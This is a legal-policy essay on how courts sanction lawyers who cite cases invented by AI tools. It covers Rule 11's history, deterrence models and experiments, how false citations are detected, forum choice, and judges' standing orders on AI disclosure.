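The word "shall" applied only after a judge had found a violation, which depended on whether an inquiry had been reasonable. A judge who disliked sanctions could avoid them by finding the inquiry reasonable. The Center's researchers had noted that mandatory sanctions could make the rule less predictable if reluctant judges never found violations. Kassin's frequent and infrequent punishers differed in how readily they found violations.

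Judges also still decided the size of the penalty. In *Weisman v. Rivlin*, a Washington, D.C., case that Kassin describes, a lawyer had mistakenly filed a claim that the federal court had no power to hear. The judge ruled that good faith was no excuse under the new rule, then awarded the defendant $200 of the $7,800 he had asked for. The rule made a penalty compulsory, but nobody could have predicted the amount from it. The awards that the Center's researchers found ranged from $10 to $50,000.

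Rule 11 required only "an appropriate sanction," so it limited judges much less than the sentencing guidelines did. Experience with the rule from 1983 to 1993 is therefore good evidence against a mandatory penalty for breaching a vague duty. It is much weaker evidence against a set penalty for citing a nonexistent case, because a judge can't avoid finding that violation by calling the lawyer's research adequate.

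### The 1993 amendment

The drafting committee thought that critics had often exaggerated, but that their complaints were "not without some merit." One problem was that the 1983 rule gave lawyers little reason to abandon a bad position, because withdrawing it did not remove the violation and might look like a confession.

The committee responded with a 21-day withdrawal period. A lawyer who wants sanctions must now send the opponent a separate motion describing the misconduct and wait 21 days before filing it. The committee's August 1991 draft already contained this procedure but still said that judges "shall" impose sanctions. The final version changed that to "may," so judges could again find a violation without imposing sanctions.

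The withdrawal period suits a doubtful legal theory better than an invented case. If a lawyer drops a weak theory, the opponent has lost little. By the time an opponent discovers that a case doesn't exist, someone has often spent hours looking for it. Rodriguez, who wants to remove the protection for such citations, objects that the opponent cannot recover those costs under Rule 11 if the citation is withdrawn in time. The opposing view is that a quick correction is what the court most wants. A lawyer who is sure to be fined may be tempted to defend the citation, as Schwartz and LoDuca did in *Mata*.

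### Must a judge who acts alone find bad faith?

The withdrawal period does not apply when a judge raises the problem without a request from the other side. The drafters of the 1993 version expected this to be unusual, and their notes are the source of the comparison with contempt of court that some appeals courts now use as a test. In the five districts that the Center studied, judges had started only 67 of 1,264 Rule 11 disputes. In 34 of those 67, they had skipped a basic protection by acting without first ordering the person to explain. The 1993 rule requires such an order, as the Western District of Virginia noted in an AI case, *Kruglyak v Home Depot USA Inc* (2025).

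It used to be unusual for judges to begin sanctions proceedings themselves, but Rodriguez found that they generally do so when the dispute is over AI misuse. The drafters' remark about contempt, written for a small minority of disputes, therefore now affects most disputes over AI misuse.

New York's bad-faith test dates from 2003, when the appeals court decided *In re Pennie & Edmonds* over Judge Underhill's dissent. The test is meant to make up for the missing chance to withdraw the paper. Rodriguez argues that it has little basis in the text or recent history of the rule, which sets the same standard of reasonable inquiry no matter who raises the problem. The test also brings back much of what the 1983 amendment was meant to remove.

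Kassin's results suggest how much the choice of test matters. Of the 225 judges who thought a lawyer's inquiry had been inadequate and gave a view on motive, 46 saw bad faith and 179 an honest failure. The bad-faith test would have prevented a judge acting alone from punishing about four-fifths of the failures these judges identified. The exact wording matters too, since a third of the judges called the violation wilful but only 17% said it showed bad faith.

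The split has produced opposite results in AI cases. In *Cohen*, a New York judge applied the bad-faith test and did not sanction the lawyer. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), a California lawyer who had cited one invented case said he had trusted Lexis+ AI, a tool from a major legal research company. The test in California's appeals region did not require the judge to find bad faith. He ruled that good faith was "no excuse," fined the lawyer and ordered him to notify his state bar.

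A judge can avoid the dispute by finding bad faith as well as carelessness. In *Heimkes*, an Alabama lawyer filed several papers with fabricated citations, and the judge concluded that the conduct went beyond recklessness. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the judge imposed sanctions under both Rule 11 and the court's inherent authority, which is its power to punish abuse of its own proceedings. A sanction based on such a finding should survive under any version of the test. However, judges who want to fine a merely careless lawyer may be tempted to describe the lawyer as dishonest.

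Rule 11 applies only in trial courts, so appeals courts use other powers. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a March 2026 decision in which the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee sanctioned two lawyers for bad-faith conduct, relying on its inherent authority and a separate rule against frivolous appeals. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit also described a power, which on its face does not require bad faith, to discipline lawyers for breaking any court rule.

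## Do unpredictable penalties weaken compliance?

Rule 11 sanctions were unpredictable in the 1980s, but many lawyers still became more cautious. Whether a predictable penalty would have worked better depends on how people weigh a small chance of punishment against the effort that doing the work properly always takes.

The simplest model is a lawyer who cares only about money. That lawyer will check a chatbot's citations if

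$$c < q \times d \times K$$

where $c$ is the cost of checking, $q$ is the chance that the unchecked text contains a false citation, $d$ is the chance that someone notices it and a judge takes it up, and $K$ is the average penalty, counting judges who impose none. Suppose $q$ is 20% and $d$ is 10%, so the lawyer has a 2% chance of facing a judge over the filing. If the average penalty is $2,000, the threat is worth $40. An hour of checking costs far more than that if the lawyer bills $300 an hour, and even ten minutes spent looking up case names costs $50.

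These percentages are only illustrations, but they show how weak a typical fine can be. At a 2% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $15,000 to justify an hour of checking. For a $2,000 penalty, the chance would have to exceed 15%.

Most lawyers have other reasons to check, such as professional duty and wanting to win, and they may also fear losing clients. If the embarrassment would cost a lawyer another $18,000, the threat rises from $40 to $400. But a lawyer who thinks AI never invents cases puts $q$ at zero, so no penalty will make that lawyer check. Pfefferkorn found that in many US cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong. News of a heavy penalty could still help by teaching such lawyers about the risk.

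### A certain fine or a lottery

Suppose two courthouses have five judges each. In the first, every judge fines lawyers $2,000 for citing an invented case. In the second, four judges only give warnings and the fifth fines lawyers $10,000. If both courthouses assign cases at random, the average fine is $2,000 in each. A lawyer who cares only about the average would be equally careful in either.

Few people treat money that way. A solo practitioner with $12,000 in savings could pay a $2,000 fine, but a $10,000 fine might mean missing the rent. The second courthouse's unpredictable penalties should therefore deter people who dislike risk in this way more than predictable penalties with the same average cost.

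Optimism, by contrast, weakens deterrence. Suppose a cautious lawyer considers a one-in-five chance of a $10,000 fine as bad as a certain loss of $2,600, which is 30% more than the average fine of $2,000. If the lawyer underestimates the chance of drawing the harsh judge as 15% and adds the same 30% margin, the threat feels as bad as a certain loss of $1,950, so a small misjudgment has cancelled the extra deterrence. Such misjudgments seem likely, since even the judges in Kassin's survey were poor at predicting their colleagues' decisions.

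Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004) tested the effect of uncertainty directly in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*. They gave 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 40 shekels each, about $8. In each of 27 choices, a student could keep the money or take another 30 shekels and risk "being caught" and fined. The researchers paid the students according to two of the choices, picked at random.

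In one round, the chance of being caught was 30% and the fine was 50 shekels. In another version, a coin toss decided whether the fine was 40 or 60 shekels. In a third, the fine was also 40 or 60, but the students did not know the odds of each. The researchers varied the chance of being caught in the same way, for example by making it either 20% or 40%. Every version had the same average chance of being caught and the same average fine, and breaking the rule was always profitable on average. The table shows how many times out of 132 the students took the extra money.

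| Chance of being caught | Known fine | Two possible fines, even odds | Two possible fines, unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 75 | 53 | 49 |
| Two possible chances, even odds | 60 | 44 | 38 |
| Two possible chances, unknown odds | 52 | 44 | 31 |

Students broke the rule 57% of the time when they knew both the chance of being fined and the amount, and 23% of the time when they were unsure of both. Varying only the fine, which is closest to the two-courthouse example, reduced violations from 57% to about 40%. Most of the effect came from the variation itself, and hiding the odds added a smaller, only marginally significant effect.

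These results are the best evidence here that unpredictable penalties can strengthen compliance. Baker and colleagues suggest that the law could use uncertainty to deter people equally well with smaller penalties. But the students knew every possible outcome, so they were unlikely to be misled by optimism, as lawyers may be. They also risked only small sums, and the chance of being caught was never below 5%.

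It also matters whether people see breaking the rule as a way to gain something or to avoid a loss. The students were choosing whether to take extra money, which is a gain. In earlier research that Baker and colleagues describe, people were more willing to claim a doubtful tax deduction if they would otherwise owe more tax than if they were due a refund. People often prefer a gamble to a certain loss, so a lawyer who sees an hour of unpaid checking as a certain loss might risk skipping it, and variation between judges could make that gamble more attractive. However, people also tend to avoid small chances of very large losses, such as suspension. The experiment does not show which tendency would be stronger for a lawyer facing a deadline.

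### When lawyers don't know how much care is enough

So far the duty has been clear and only the penalty has varied, but under Rule 11 lawyers also have to guess what a judge will consider a reasonable inquiry. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that uncertainty about what the law requires can make people either too careless or too careful, even if they are indifferent to risk.

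In their model, $x$ measures how careless a person is. Carelessness saves that person $B(x)$ and imposes an expected cost of $L(x)$ on others. $F(x)$ is the chance that a court will decide that $x$ was too careless and make the person pay the whole cost. The person therefore expects to gain

$$B(x) - F(x)L(x)$$

The best level of carelessness for society is $x^*$, where being slightly more careless would save the person exactly as much as it would cost others. At that point, the person's gain from a little more carelessness is

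$$[1-F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*) - F'(x^*)\,L(x^*)$$

where $L'$ is the harm that a little more carelessness adds and $F'$ is how much it raises the chance of liability. The first term encourages carelessness, because the person may escape without paying for the extra harm. The second encourages caution, because taking more care reduces the chance of having to pay anything. If the whole expression is positive, people take too little care, and if it is negative, they take too much.

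A similar calculation works for a fixed fine. Suppose another hour of reading the cited cases would cost a lawyer $300 and save the opponent and the court $100 on average, so it is not worthwhile overall. If a judge is certain to examine the brief, and the hour would cut the chance of a $2,000 fine from 30% to 10%, it is worth $400 to the lawyer, who will spend it. If judges examine only one brief in 50, the same hour is worth $8 to the lawyer, who will skip it even if it would save other people $1,000.

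The usual advice is to divide the harm by the chance of punishment, so an offence that costs others $1,000 and is punished one time in ten carries a $10,000 penalty. Calfee and Craswell show that for a fixed fine this is right only if people have two options, such as committing an offence or not. Checking whether a cited case exists is close to a two-option choice. But lawyers can take more or less care in reading cases to describe them accurately, so the court should divide the extra harm from slightly less care by the resulting increase in the chance of punishment. For errors in describing cases, the usual advice can produce fines that make lawyers too cautious.

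The effect of uncertainty depends most on the penalty for a slight breach. Calfee and Craswell found that if this penalty starts near zero and grows with the harm, uncertainty about the standard can only make people too careless. If even a slight breach brings a large penalty, people may take too much care, especially if they are risk-averse. A $1,000 fine for one badly described case could therefore make careful lawyers waste time, while doing little to change lawyers who don't expect anyone to check.

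### More punishment or more severe punishment?

In the simple condition, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its size. Rodriguez draws on a theory of deterrence that treats the chance and size of punishment as separate factors and adds a third, speed. Delayed punishment gives a lawyer time to repeat the offence. In an Indiana case Rodriguez cites, a lawyer filed nonexistent citations on three occasions.

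Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the chance or the size of a penalty deters people more. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found that raising the severity deterred people more than an equivalent rise in the probability. She noted that this contrasts with research on real crime. Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, found that potential violators responded strongly to the expected chance of punishment but not to the size of the penalty.

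Getting caught harms lawyers even without a fine, unlike participants in a laboratory experiment. Suppose a lawyer has a 2% chance of being caught, which would bring a $2,000 fine and $8,000 in lost business and embarrassment. The expected loss is $200. Doubling the fine raises it to $240, while doubling the chance of detection raises it to $400.

Heavier penalties could also make punishment rarer. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) models how higher fines may make people less willing to punish when the law is uncertain, which would weaken the fines' deterrent effect. Many judges in Kassin's survey showed similar reluctance and ignored the duty to sanction violations. But in Baumann and Friehe's experiment, the quality of the evidence changed how often people punished, while the size of the penalty did not. A citation to a nonexistent case is unusually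 clear evidence, so judges may be less reluctant to punish it than a weak legal argument.

### Rising cases and larger fines

The strongest argument that current penalties fail is that recorded cases have increased as the penalties have grown. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions worldwide in Charlotin's database, about 90% of them from 2025. Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six a day by December. The total reached 2,334 by late November 2026.

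Judges increased monetary sanctions during the same period. In April 2025 Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, put the usual sanction at $1,500 to $5,000. By December, according to Bloomberg Government, a federal court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500, and a law firm and one of its partners in Illinois had to pay the opposing firm $59,500. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports at least $145,000 in US sanctions for fabricated citations in the first quarter of 2026. Its total is incomplete because it includes only $250 for February, when the Tenth Circuit alone fined a lawyer $1,000.

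Like the two Alabama judges, other courts have concluded that smaller penalties did not work. The judge in the Indiana case wrote in May 2025 that penalties on other lawyers "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent." In *Parker v. Costco*, another case that Rodriguez cites, a federal court in Washington state said much the same in November. In March 2026, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee ordered the two lawyers it sanctioned for bad faith to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs. According to ComplexDiscovery, the court chose a heavier penalty because smaller fines had proved inadequate.

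Both of those lawyers had already been disciplined. Tennessee's Supreme Court had publicly censured one of them in 2017 for a lack of candour. While the other was briefing the same appeals, a federal trial court suspended him for five years for lying to it. If a five-year suspension didn't make him careful, a larger fine seems unlikely to.

But judges see only the lawyers whom penalties failed to deter, not those who corrected a brief before filing it because they were worried about being penalized. They would have the same impression that deterrence has failed even if penalties had stopped nine in ten would-be offenders.

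The rising count does not settle the question either, because it depends on how many filings use AI, how often a false citation survives the lawyer's checks, and how often someone notices and a judge writes about it. If the number of filings that use AI tripled and the chance of detection rose by half, while fear of sanctions cut the error rate in half, the number of recorded cases would still more than double.

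Both of the other factors have probably risen. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at US private firms said they used generative AI at work. Judges and opposing lawyers now know how to spot AI misuse, and opponents have learned that they can recover the cost of finding it. Judges may also be raising penalties because they are seeing more cases.

The same caution applies to the apparent decline in 2026. Larger fines could explain it, but so could better models, and late additions to the database may yet erase it. By late November 2026, Charlotin had found about 230 more decisions from earlier years than he had recorded in late December 2025.

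Rodriguez argues that the present system has failed to deter misuse, but relies on the number of cases and on judges' comments. The article does not compare the same courts before and after a change in penalties. Even that comparison could mislead if it counted court opinions rather than errors in filings, because a court that announces tougher penalties may also start looking harder for errors.

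### Who gets caught

Penalties fall mostly on lawyers for whom checking is relatively hard. Most of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's cases work alone or in small firms, and she points out that they often have heavy caseloads and little support. A large firm can give the checking to a junior lawyer or librarian, while a solo lawyer has to make time to do it.

Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. In the United States, many plaintiffs' lawyers are paid only if they win, so they may earn nothing for an extra hour of checking, whereas defendants' lawyers can often bill for it. That would make compliance more expensive for plaintiffs' lawyers, though Pfefferkorn did not test this explanation.

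Checking whether a case exists might now take a minute with a free tool such as those from the Free Law Project. At $300 an hour, that is $5 of a lawyer's time, which is less than the $40 threat in the first example. A lawyer who still doesn't check probably trusts the AI or hasn't thought about the risk, rather than having calculated the odds and taken the chance.

Pfefferkorn doubts that warnings will reach every lawyer until courts require all lawyers to declare that they understand AI's unreliability and state bars require training on it. She expects some to sign the declaration and file false citations anyway. For these lawyers, a short warning on the filing page might do more than raising the average fine by $1,000. A published penalty could also serve as a warning if it appeared there, but a court has less to print when judges can impose any sanction.

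### Who has to look

False citations can get past judges. Rodriguez reports that in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), Judge Michael Wilner in California was at least intrigued by the authorities cited in a brief. He did not discover that some were fake until he tried to read them, and he wrote that he could have included them in an order. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case, a Georgia trial court did sign an order that cited fake cases. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, and the fake cases were discovered when the wife appealed.

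Opposing lawyers have more reason to look for false citations, because they have to answer the argument. Yet Rule 11's 21-day waiting period gives them little incentive to report what they find. An opponent who mentions the false citation in a brief without waiting loses the chance to recover the cost under the rule. Rodriguez points out that the waiting period also fits poorly with lawyers' ethical duty to report serious dishonesty by other lawyers. Someone who quietly withdraws one false citation can repeat the mistake with no record of the first.

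Rodriguez wants to remove the waiting period for AI fabrications and let judges award fees even when they start the proceedings themselves. That would raise the cost of being caught and the reward for catching someone. If better incentives raised $d$ from 10% to 50% in the first example, the threat would grow from $40 to $200. With $d$ still at 10%, a court would need an average penalty of $10,000 to match that.

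Some courts have instead started to penalize parties and lawyers who miss fabrications in an opponent's filings. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court sanctioned a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for fabricated citations and quotations. The court also found the appeal frivolous, but it refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not told the court about the fabrications. Two months later, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked nonexistent cases cited by an opponent, though it did not sanction him.

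In a dispute over a dog, fake cases ended up in a court order. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a pet he had owned with his former partner. Her lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. His lawyer replied without noticing they were fake and later drafted a proposed order that cited them as real, which the trial court adopted. The appeals court agreed in March 2026 that relying on the cases was an error, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had submitted the order.

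Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope." His objection is strongest in a case like *Noland*, where refusing the fees left the side that had to answer a frivolous appeal uncompensated and may have reduced what the lawyer who filed it owed. The dog case is easier to defend, since the lawyer herself put the false cases before the judge.

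Software could do some of this work without making opponents responsible for it. If a court ran every filing through a citation checker, $d$ would approach 100% for nonexistent cases. With $q$ still at 20%, an average penalty of just over $250 would justify $50 of checking. A person would have to review any false match. The software would also miss many real cases that the lawyer had misdescribed, so judges and opponents would still have to find those.

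### The cost of too much caution

Stronger deterrence is not always better. Johnston (1991) notes in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, a study of accident law, that vague legal tests can discourage risky but useful activities as well as fail to discourage harmful ones. Lawyers reported a similar effect from Rule 11 in 1991, when nearly a fifth said they had turned away or discouraged a claim they thought had some merit.

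With AI, people who can't afford a lawyer may be the most likely to lose a useful tool. Pfefferkorn attributes their reliance on cheap or free AI to the price of legal help. Charlotin, who has recorded their mistakes every day, told Bloomberg Government that AI has still improved access to justice. A tenant who reads about a $10,000 sanction and decides not to use AI may file a worse answer to an eviction claim, or none. Judges often treat such litigants leniently, so the tenant may be reacting to a penalty that a judge would be unlikely to impose.

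Pressing opponents to check citations also costs money. Wilkinson said that lawyers used to check the other side's citations only if something looked odd or the point was not routine. If one brief in 100 contains an invented case and every opponent spends an extra hour checking at $300 an hour, each discovery costs $30,000. The real cost is lower because lawyers should read the important cases anyway, but clients who pay by the hour will bear most of the rest.

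## Do people look for the more lenient forum?

A lawyer who fears a harsh judge can check citations more carefully or try to get the case before a more lenient one. Lawyers call the second response forum shopping, and researchers can do something similar when they decide where to post a paper. People do this only if they have a real choice, know in advance which forum is more lenient, and care enough about leniency to give up the other advantages of the forum they would have picked.

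AI penalties alone seldom seem large enough to matter much in choosing a court. Suppose one court's average penalty for an invented citation is $2,000 and another's is $10,000, and a careless lawyer has a 2% chance of being penalized for each filing. Choosing the milder court saves the lawyer an average of $160 per filing, or $3,200 over 20 filings. If the dispute is worth $5 million and the chance of winning is one percentage point higher in the harsher court, choosing the milder one costs the client an average of $50,000.

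Differences in duties could matter more than differences in penalties, because duties apply to every filing, including those by careful lawyers. If the AI certificate a judge requires takes half an hour at $300 an hour, certifying 20 filings costs $3,000. That is about as much as the careless lawyer saved by avoiding the harsher court, but far less than a small change in the odds of winning is worth.

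### Eight places to bring a patent case

Patent owners can often choose among several courts, so their lawyers have good reason to compare them. *Current AI Usage Rules in the Most Popular Patent Infringement Case Venues* (2026), a survey by the law firm Sidley, covers seven federal trial courts and the International Trade Commission, an agency that can block imports that infringe US patents. The table shows its findings from early September 2026.

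| Venue | AI rule for the whole venue | Individual judges' requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Texas | All filers must verify AI-assisted text | Two judges also require certificates |
| Western Texas | None | One judge requires a certificate naming the tool |
| Northern California | None | Labels, certificates, records of prompts, or a reminder of Rule 11 |
| Central California | None | Declarations, certificates, or a reminder of Rule 11 |
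| Northern Illinois | None | Mostly reminders of existing rules |
| New Jersey | None | Two judges require certificates |
| Delaware | None found | None found |
| International Trade Commission | None found | None found |

Duties can differ as much within one court as between courts. Sidley quotes 12 judges in Central California. Nine require filers to disclose AI use, at least in some briefs, and one of them, Kenly Kiya Kato, also publishes a fixed fine. The other three treat the ordinary signature as enough. In Northern California, two judges require lawyers to keep a record of every AI prompt, while several of their colleagues only remind lawyers that they are responsible for what they file.

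A careful lawyer could violate some of these orders unknowingly. Magistrate Judge John Love in Eastern Texas presumes that a filing without a certificate contains no AI-drafted text. A lawyer who used AI and checked every line, but had never seen Love's order, would therefore make a false statement to the court by omitting the certificate.

Other orders have gaps. Magistrate Judge Justin Quinn in New Jersey requires a certificate from anyone who uses generative AI, but exempts Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal research services. The lawyer in *Flowz Digital* who cited an invented case had trusted Lexis+ AI, so he could have filed the same brief before Quinn without a certificate. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) adds that many orders confuse AI in general with generative AI, so it is hard to tell whether they cover grammar checkers.

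These differences can also change while a lawsuit is pending. Western Texas had no AI orders until Judge Ernest Gonzalez issued one on June 25, 2026, and Judge Marcia Crone in Eastern Texas issued hers in July. Standing orders normally apply to pending cases as well as new ones. The latest rules go beyond written filings. One federal judge barred lawyers from using chatbots to answer questions during hearings in her court after catching a lawyer doing so (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*).

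### Who gets to choose a court

Self-represented litigants rarely have much choice of court. A tenant has to answer an eviction claim wherever the landlord filed it. Canadian tribunals punish misuse less often than courts do, but the type of dispute usually determines whether a tribunal or a court hears the case.

Even patent owners have less choice of where to sue than the table suggests. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2017, they can sue a US company only in the state where it is incorporated, or where it has a regular place of business and has allegedly infringed the patent. Many large companies are incorporated in Delaware, so it would attract patent suits whatever its judges thought about AI.

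Random assignment limits the choice further. A patent owner who files in Central California doesn't know whether the judge will be one of the nine who want a statement about AI or one of the three who don't. The exception is a courthouse where one judge hears every case. Barker (2023), in *Standing Orders*, found that a single district judge handled every case in three of the seven divisions of the Western District of Texas, so a plaintiff who could file there could pick the judge.

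Waco, another division of that district, shows how strongly plaintiffs respond when the difference is large. Alan Albright became its only district judge in 2018 and openly invited patent suits. Waco had received very few before then, but by 2021 it was getting more than a fifth of the country's new ones. Plaintiffs liked his early trial dates and his reluctance to transfer or pause cases, which put pressure on defendants to settle. In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered Waco's patent cases to be randomly assigned among a dozen judges, and filings fell.

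An early trial date can be worth millions of dollars in a patent case, while the AI duties in the table probably cost a few thousand at most. The Waco example doesn't show the smallest difference that would make people change forums, but the differences between AI rules are far smaller than the one that drew patent cases to Waco.

Sanctions have influenced the choice of court before. Some lawyers in Kritzer and Zemans's 1991 survey had chosen a state court because of Rule 11. At the time, anyone with a doubtful legal theory risked sanctions under the rule, and could keep the theory by going to state court. But a lawyer can avoid punishment for citing an invented case by deleting the citation, without changing courts.

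It is hard to tell from counts of sanctions such as Charlotin's whether anyone now picks a court for its approach to AI, because they don't record why a case was in that court. Texas offers a possible test, because the Eastern District extended its AI rule from self-represented litigants to everyone in December 2025, while the Western District had no AI rules for another seven months. If the change deterred lawyers from filing there, the Eastern District's share of cases filed by lawyers should have fallen during those months. The effect would probably be small, since Rule 11 already required lawyers to check their filings.

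### Delaware punishes misuse without an AI rule

A patent owner who wanted to avoid AI rules might choose Delaware's federal court, where Sidley found none. But even without such a rule, a magistrate judge there found that three lawyers whose brief cited authorities invented by AI had violated the rules of professional conduct, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, their Delaware local counsel, was spared. He said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

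Another patent lawyer in the same court escaped punishment in August 2026. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Choe-Groves describes how the lawyer used an AI tool called Strongsuit to outline and draft a brief about the meaning of his client's patent. He skipped from section to section while editing and missed one page, so he filed a brief that proposed the wrong meaning for some terms. He noticed the mistake and told his opponents, and the two sides then told the court. The opponents had to withdraw the arguments they had written in reply.

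The lawyer argued that he hadn't broken Rule 11 because the law he cited was real. Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves declined to sanction him because he had been prompt and candid, and contrasted him with the lawyers in *Mata*. She warned that further AI mistakes in the case might bring sanctions. The ruling is of limited use to litigants trying to predict how Delaware treats AI errors, because Choe-Groves was visiting from the Court of International Trade.

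Delaware's state courts punish misuse too. The lawyer who deleted the quotation marks from his invented quotations was appearing in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a case in the state's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes. The defendants had pointed out the errors in January 2026. The lawyer complained that they had gone to the judge without speaking to him first, and Brinsa quotes the reply that there was "nothing to negotiate."

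On November 13 a Delaware Chancery Court judge ordered a Richards Layton & Finger attorney to pay $2,500 under Rule 11 but did not penalize his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Avoiding courts with AI rules may therefore spare a lawyer from filing a certificate, but it offers little protection against a penalty.

### How far judges' own rules reach

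Judges were writing their own rules long before ChatGPT. J. Campbell Barker, a federal judge in Eastern Texas, checked court websites in February 2023, three months before the first AI orders. He found that 434 of the 603 active district judges (72%) had at least one standing order. The orders covered matters such as page limits, paper copies and trial exhibits. In busy courts, 85% of judges had a standing order, compared with 61% in courts below the recommended workload. AI orders added another topic to the rules that many lawyers already had to look up for each judge.

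An early Law360 count found 23 AI orders, signed by about 2% of more than 1,600 district and magistrate judges. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, an online tracker, now lists 688 entries on AI in court filings, but that total isn't comparable with Law360's because it includes decisions in individual cases. The tracker tags 145 entries as requiring disclosure or verification and only five as prohibiting AI.

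Many litigants may not know that these orders exist. Under the federal rules, a judge can't penalize someone for breaking a standing order unless that person had actual notice of it in that case, and posting it online is not enough. Yet Barker found only six district courts with a local rule telling parties to look for their judge's orders, and two of those rules covered only paper copies. Of the courts whose judges had standing orders, 67% did not mention them in their guidance for self-represented litigants. A judge could still punish someone for citing an invented case under Rule 11, which needs no such notice, but fining someone for a missing AI certificate would be harder to justify.

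A judge can get around the problem by writing an order for a single person, who could then hardly claim not to know the rule. Ropes & Gray describes a plaintiff who told Magistrate Judge Mitchell that he knew little about legal research and had believed his sources were accurate. Mitchell imposed no sanction, but ordered him to attach a sworn declaration to any future filing prepared with generative AI. The declaration had to name the tool, mark the text it had written and confirm that the text was accurate.

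### A rule for the whole court or for each judge?

The first court orders on AI followed within days of the publicity about *Mata*, and they already differed. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required a certificate at the start of each case covering any text that generative AI would draft. A week later, Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required disclosure of any AI used "in any way" in a filing, which, read literally, includes a grammar checker.

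Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, argue that court orders requiring such disclosure or certification do more harm than good. Grimm is a retired federal judge, and the other two are professors at the University of Waterloo. They say the orders confuse and burden litigants, may reveal lawyers' private preparation, and discourage the use of tools that could help people without lawyers. Rule 11 and professional ethics already require filers to check their work. If a court wants an AI rule, they would prefer one local rule for all its judges, adopted after public comment, because commenters can spot bad definitions before the rule takes effect. They would still let judges include a warning in their orders, and would accept requiring self-represented litigants to disclose AI help.

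They doubt that a standing order could deter anyone whom Rule 11 does not. That seems right about lawyers who know the risk and ignore it, but a certificate could still warn those who don't know it. A court-wide rule could require the same certificate, so this doesn't justify each judge writing a different one.

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sought public comment on a proposed AI rule. It would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a document or that a human had checked and approved all the generated text, according to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). The court's *Submitted Comments Compiled* (2024) lists 17 commenters. More than a dozen lawyers raised concerns that the rule was unnecessary or ambiguous, or could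 put lawyers off useful tools, and a federal judge in Texas also opposed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024).

In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided against a special rule on AI "at this time." In its notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded filers to check their work and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse. Less than two years later, it sanctioned Heather Hersh in *Fletcher*.

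The comment process brought out objections before the rule could burden anyone, as Grossman and her colleagues would have hoped. But it didn't produce uniformity. Love, Crone and Gonzalez all sit in Texas, within the Fifth Circuit, and each has since required a certificate much like the one the appeals court rejected. The process also favours people who have time to comment. Lawyers from large firms such as Norton Rose Fulbright sent comments to the Fifth Circuit, but self-represented litigants are much less likely to follow a court's rulemaking.

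A nationwide rule seems unlikely soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that federal officials are moving towards shelving a prominent AI project, partly because they cannot agree on a definition of AI and partly because rulemaking is slow.

### Letting judges experiment

The best argument for letting individual judges go first is that rulemaking is slow, while a judge can write an order in a week and drop it when it doesn't work. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago seems to have dropped his. In June 2023 he required filers to name the AI tool and explain how they had used it, but Sidley's survey now lists him among the judges who rely on Rule 11. A 1995 plan for the federal courts, which Barker describes, accepted that local rules and standing orders allow experiments, though it also warned against the "balkanization" of federal practice.

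Courts can also learn from one another. The federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan based its AI rule on the one in Eastern Texas, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Barker found only one district, Eastern Texas, with a rule requiring regular review of standing orders and of whether any should become local rules. Without such a review, different orders can remain in force indefinitely even if some work better than others.

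So far, courts have tried different rules without measuring the results. Central California would be a good place to start measuring, since some judges there require a declaration and others rely on the signature, and random assignment would make their cases comparable. Software could check a sample of filings for nonexistent cases. If 2% of filings contained one under the judges who rely on signatures and 1% under the others, a researcher would need about 2,300 filings from each group to detect the difference reliably. The comparison might understate the effect of declarations, because a lawyer who starts checking citations for one judge will probably check them for the others too.

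### Researchers can simply post elsewhere

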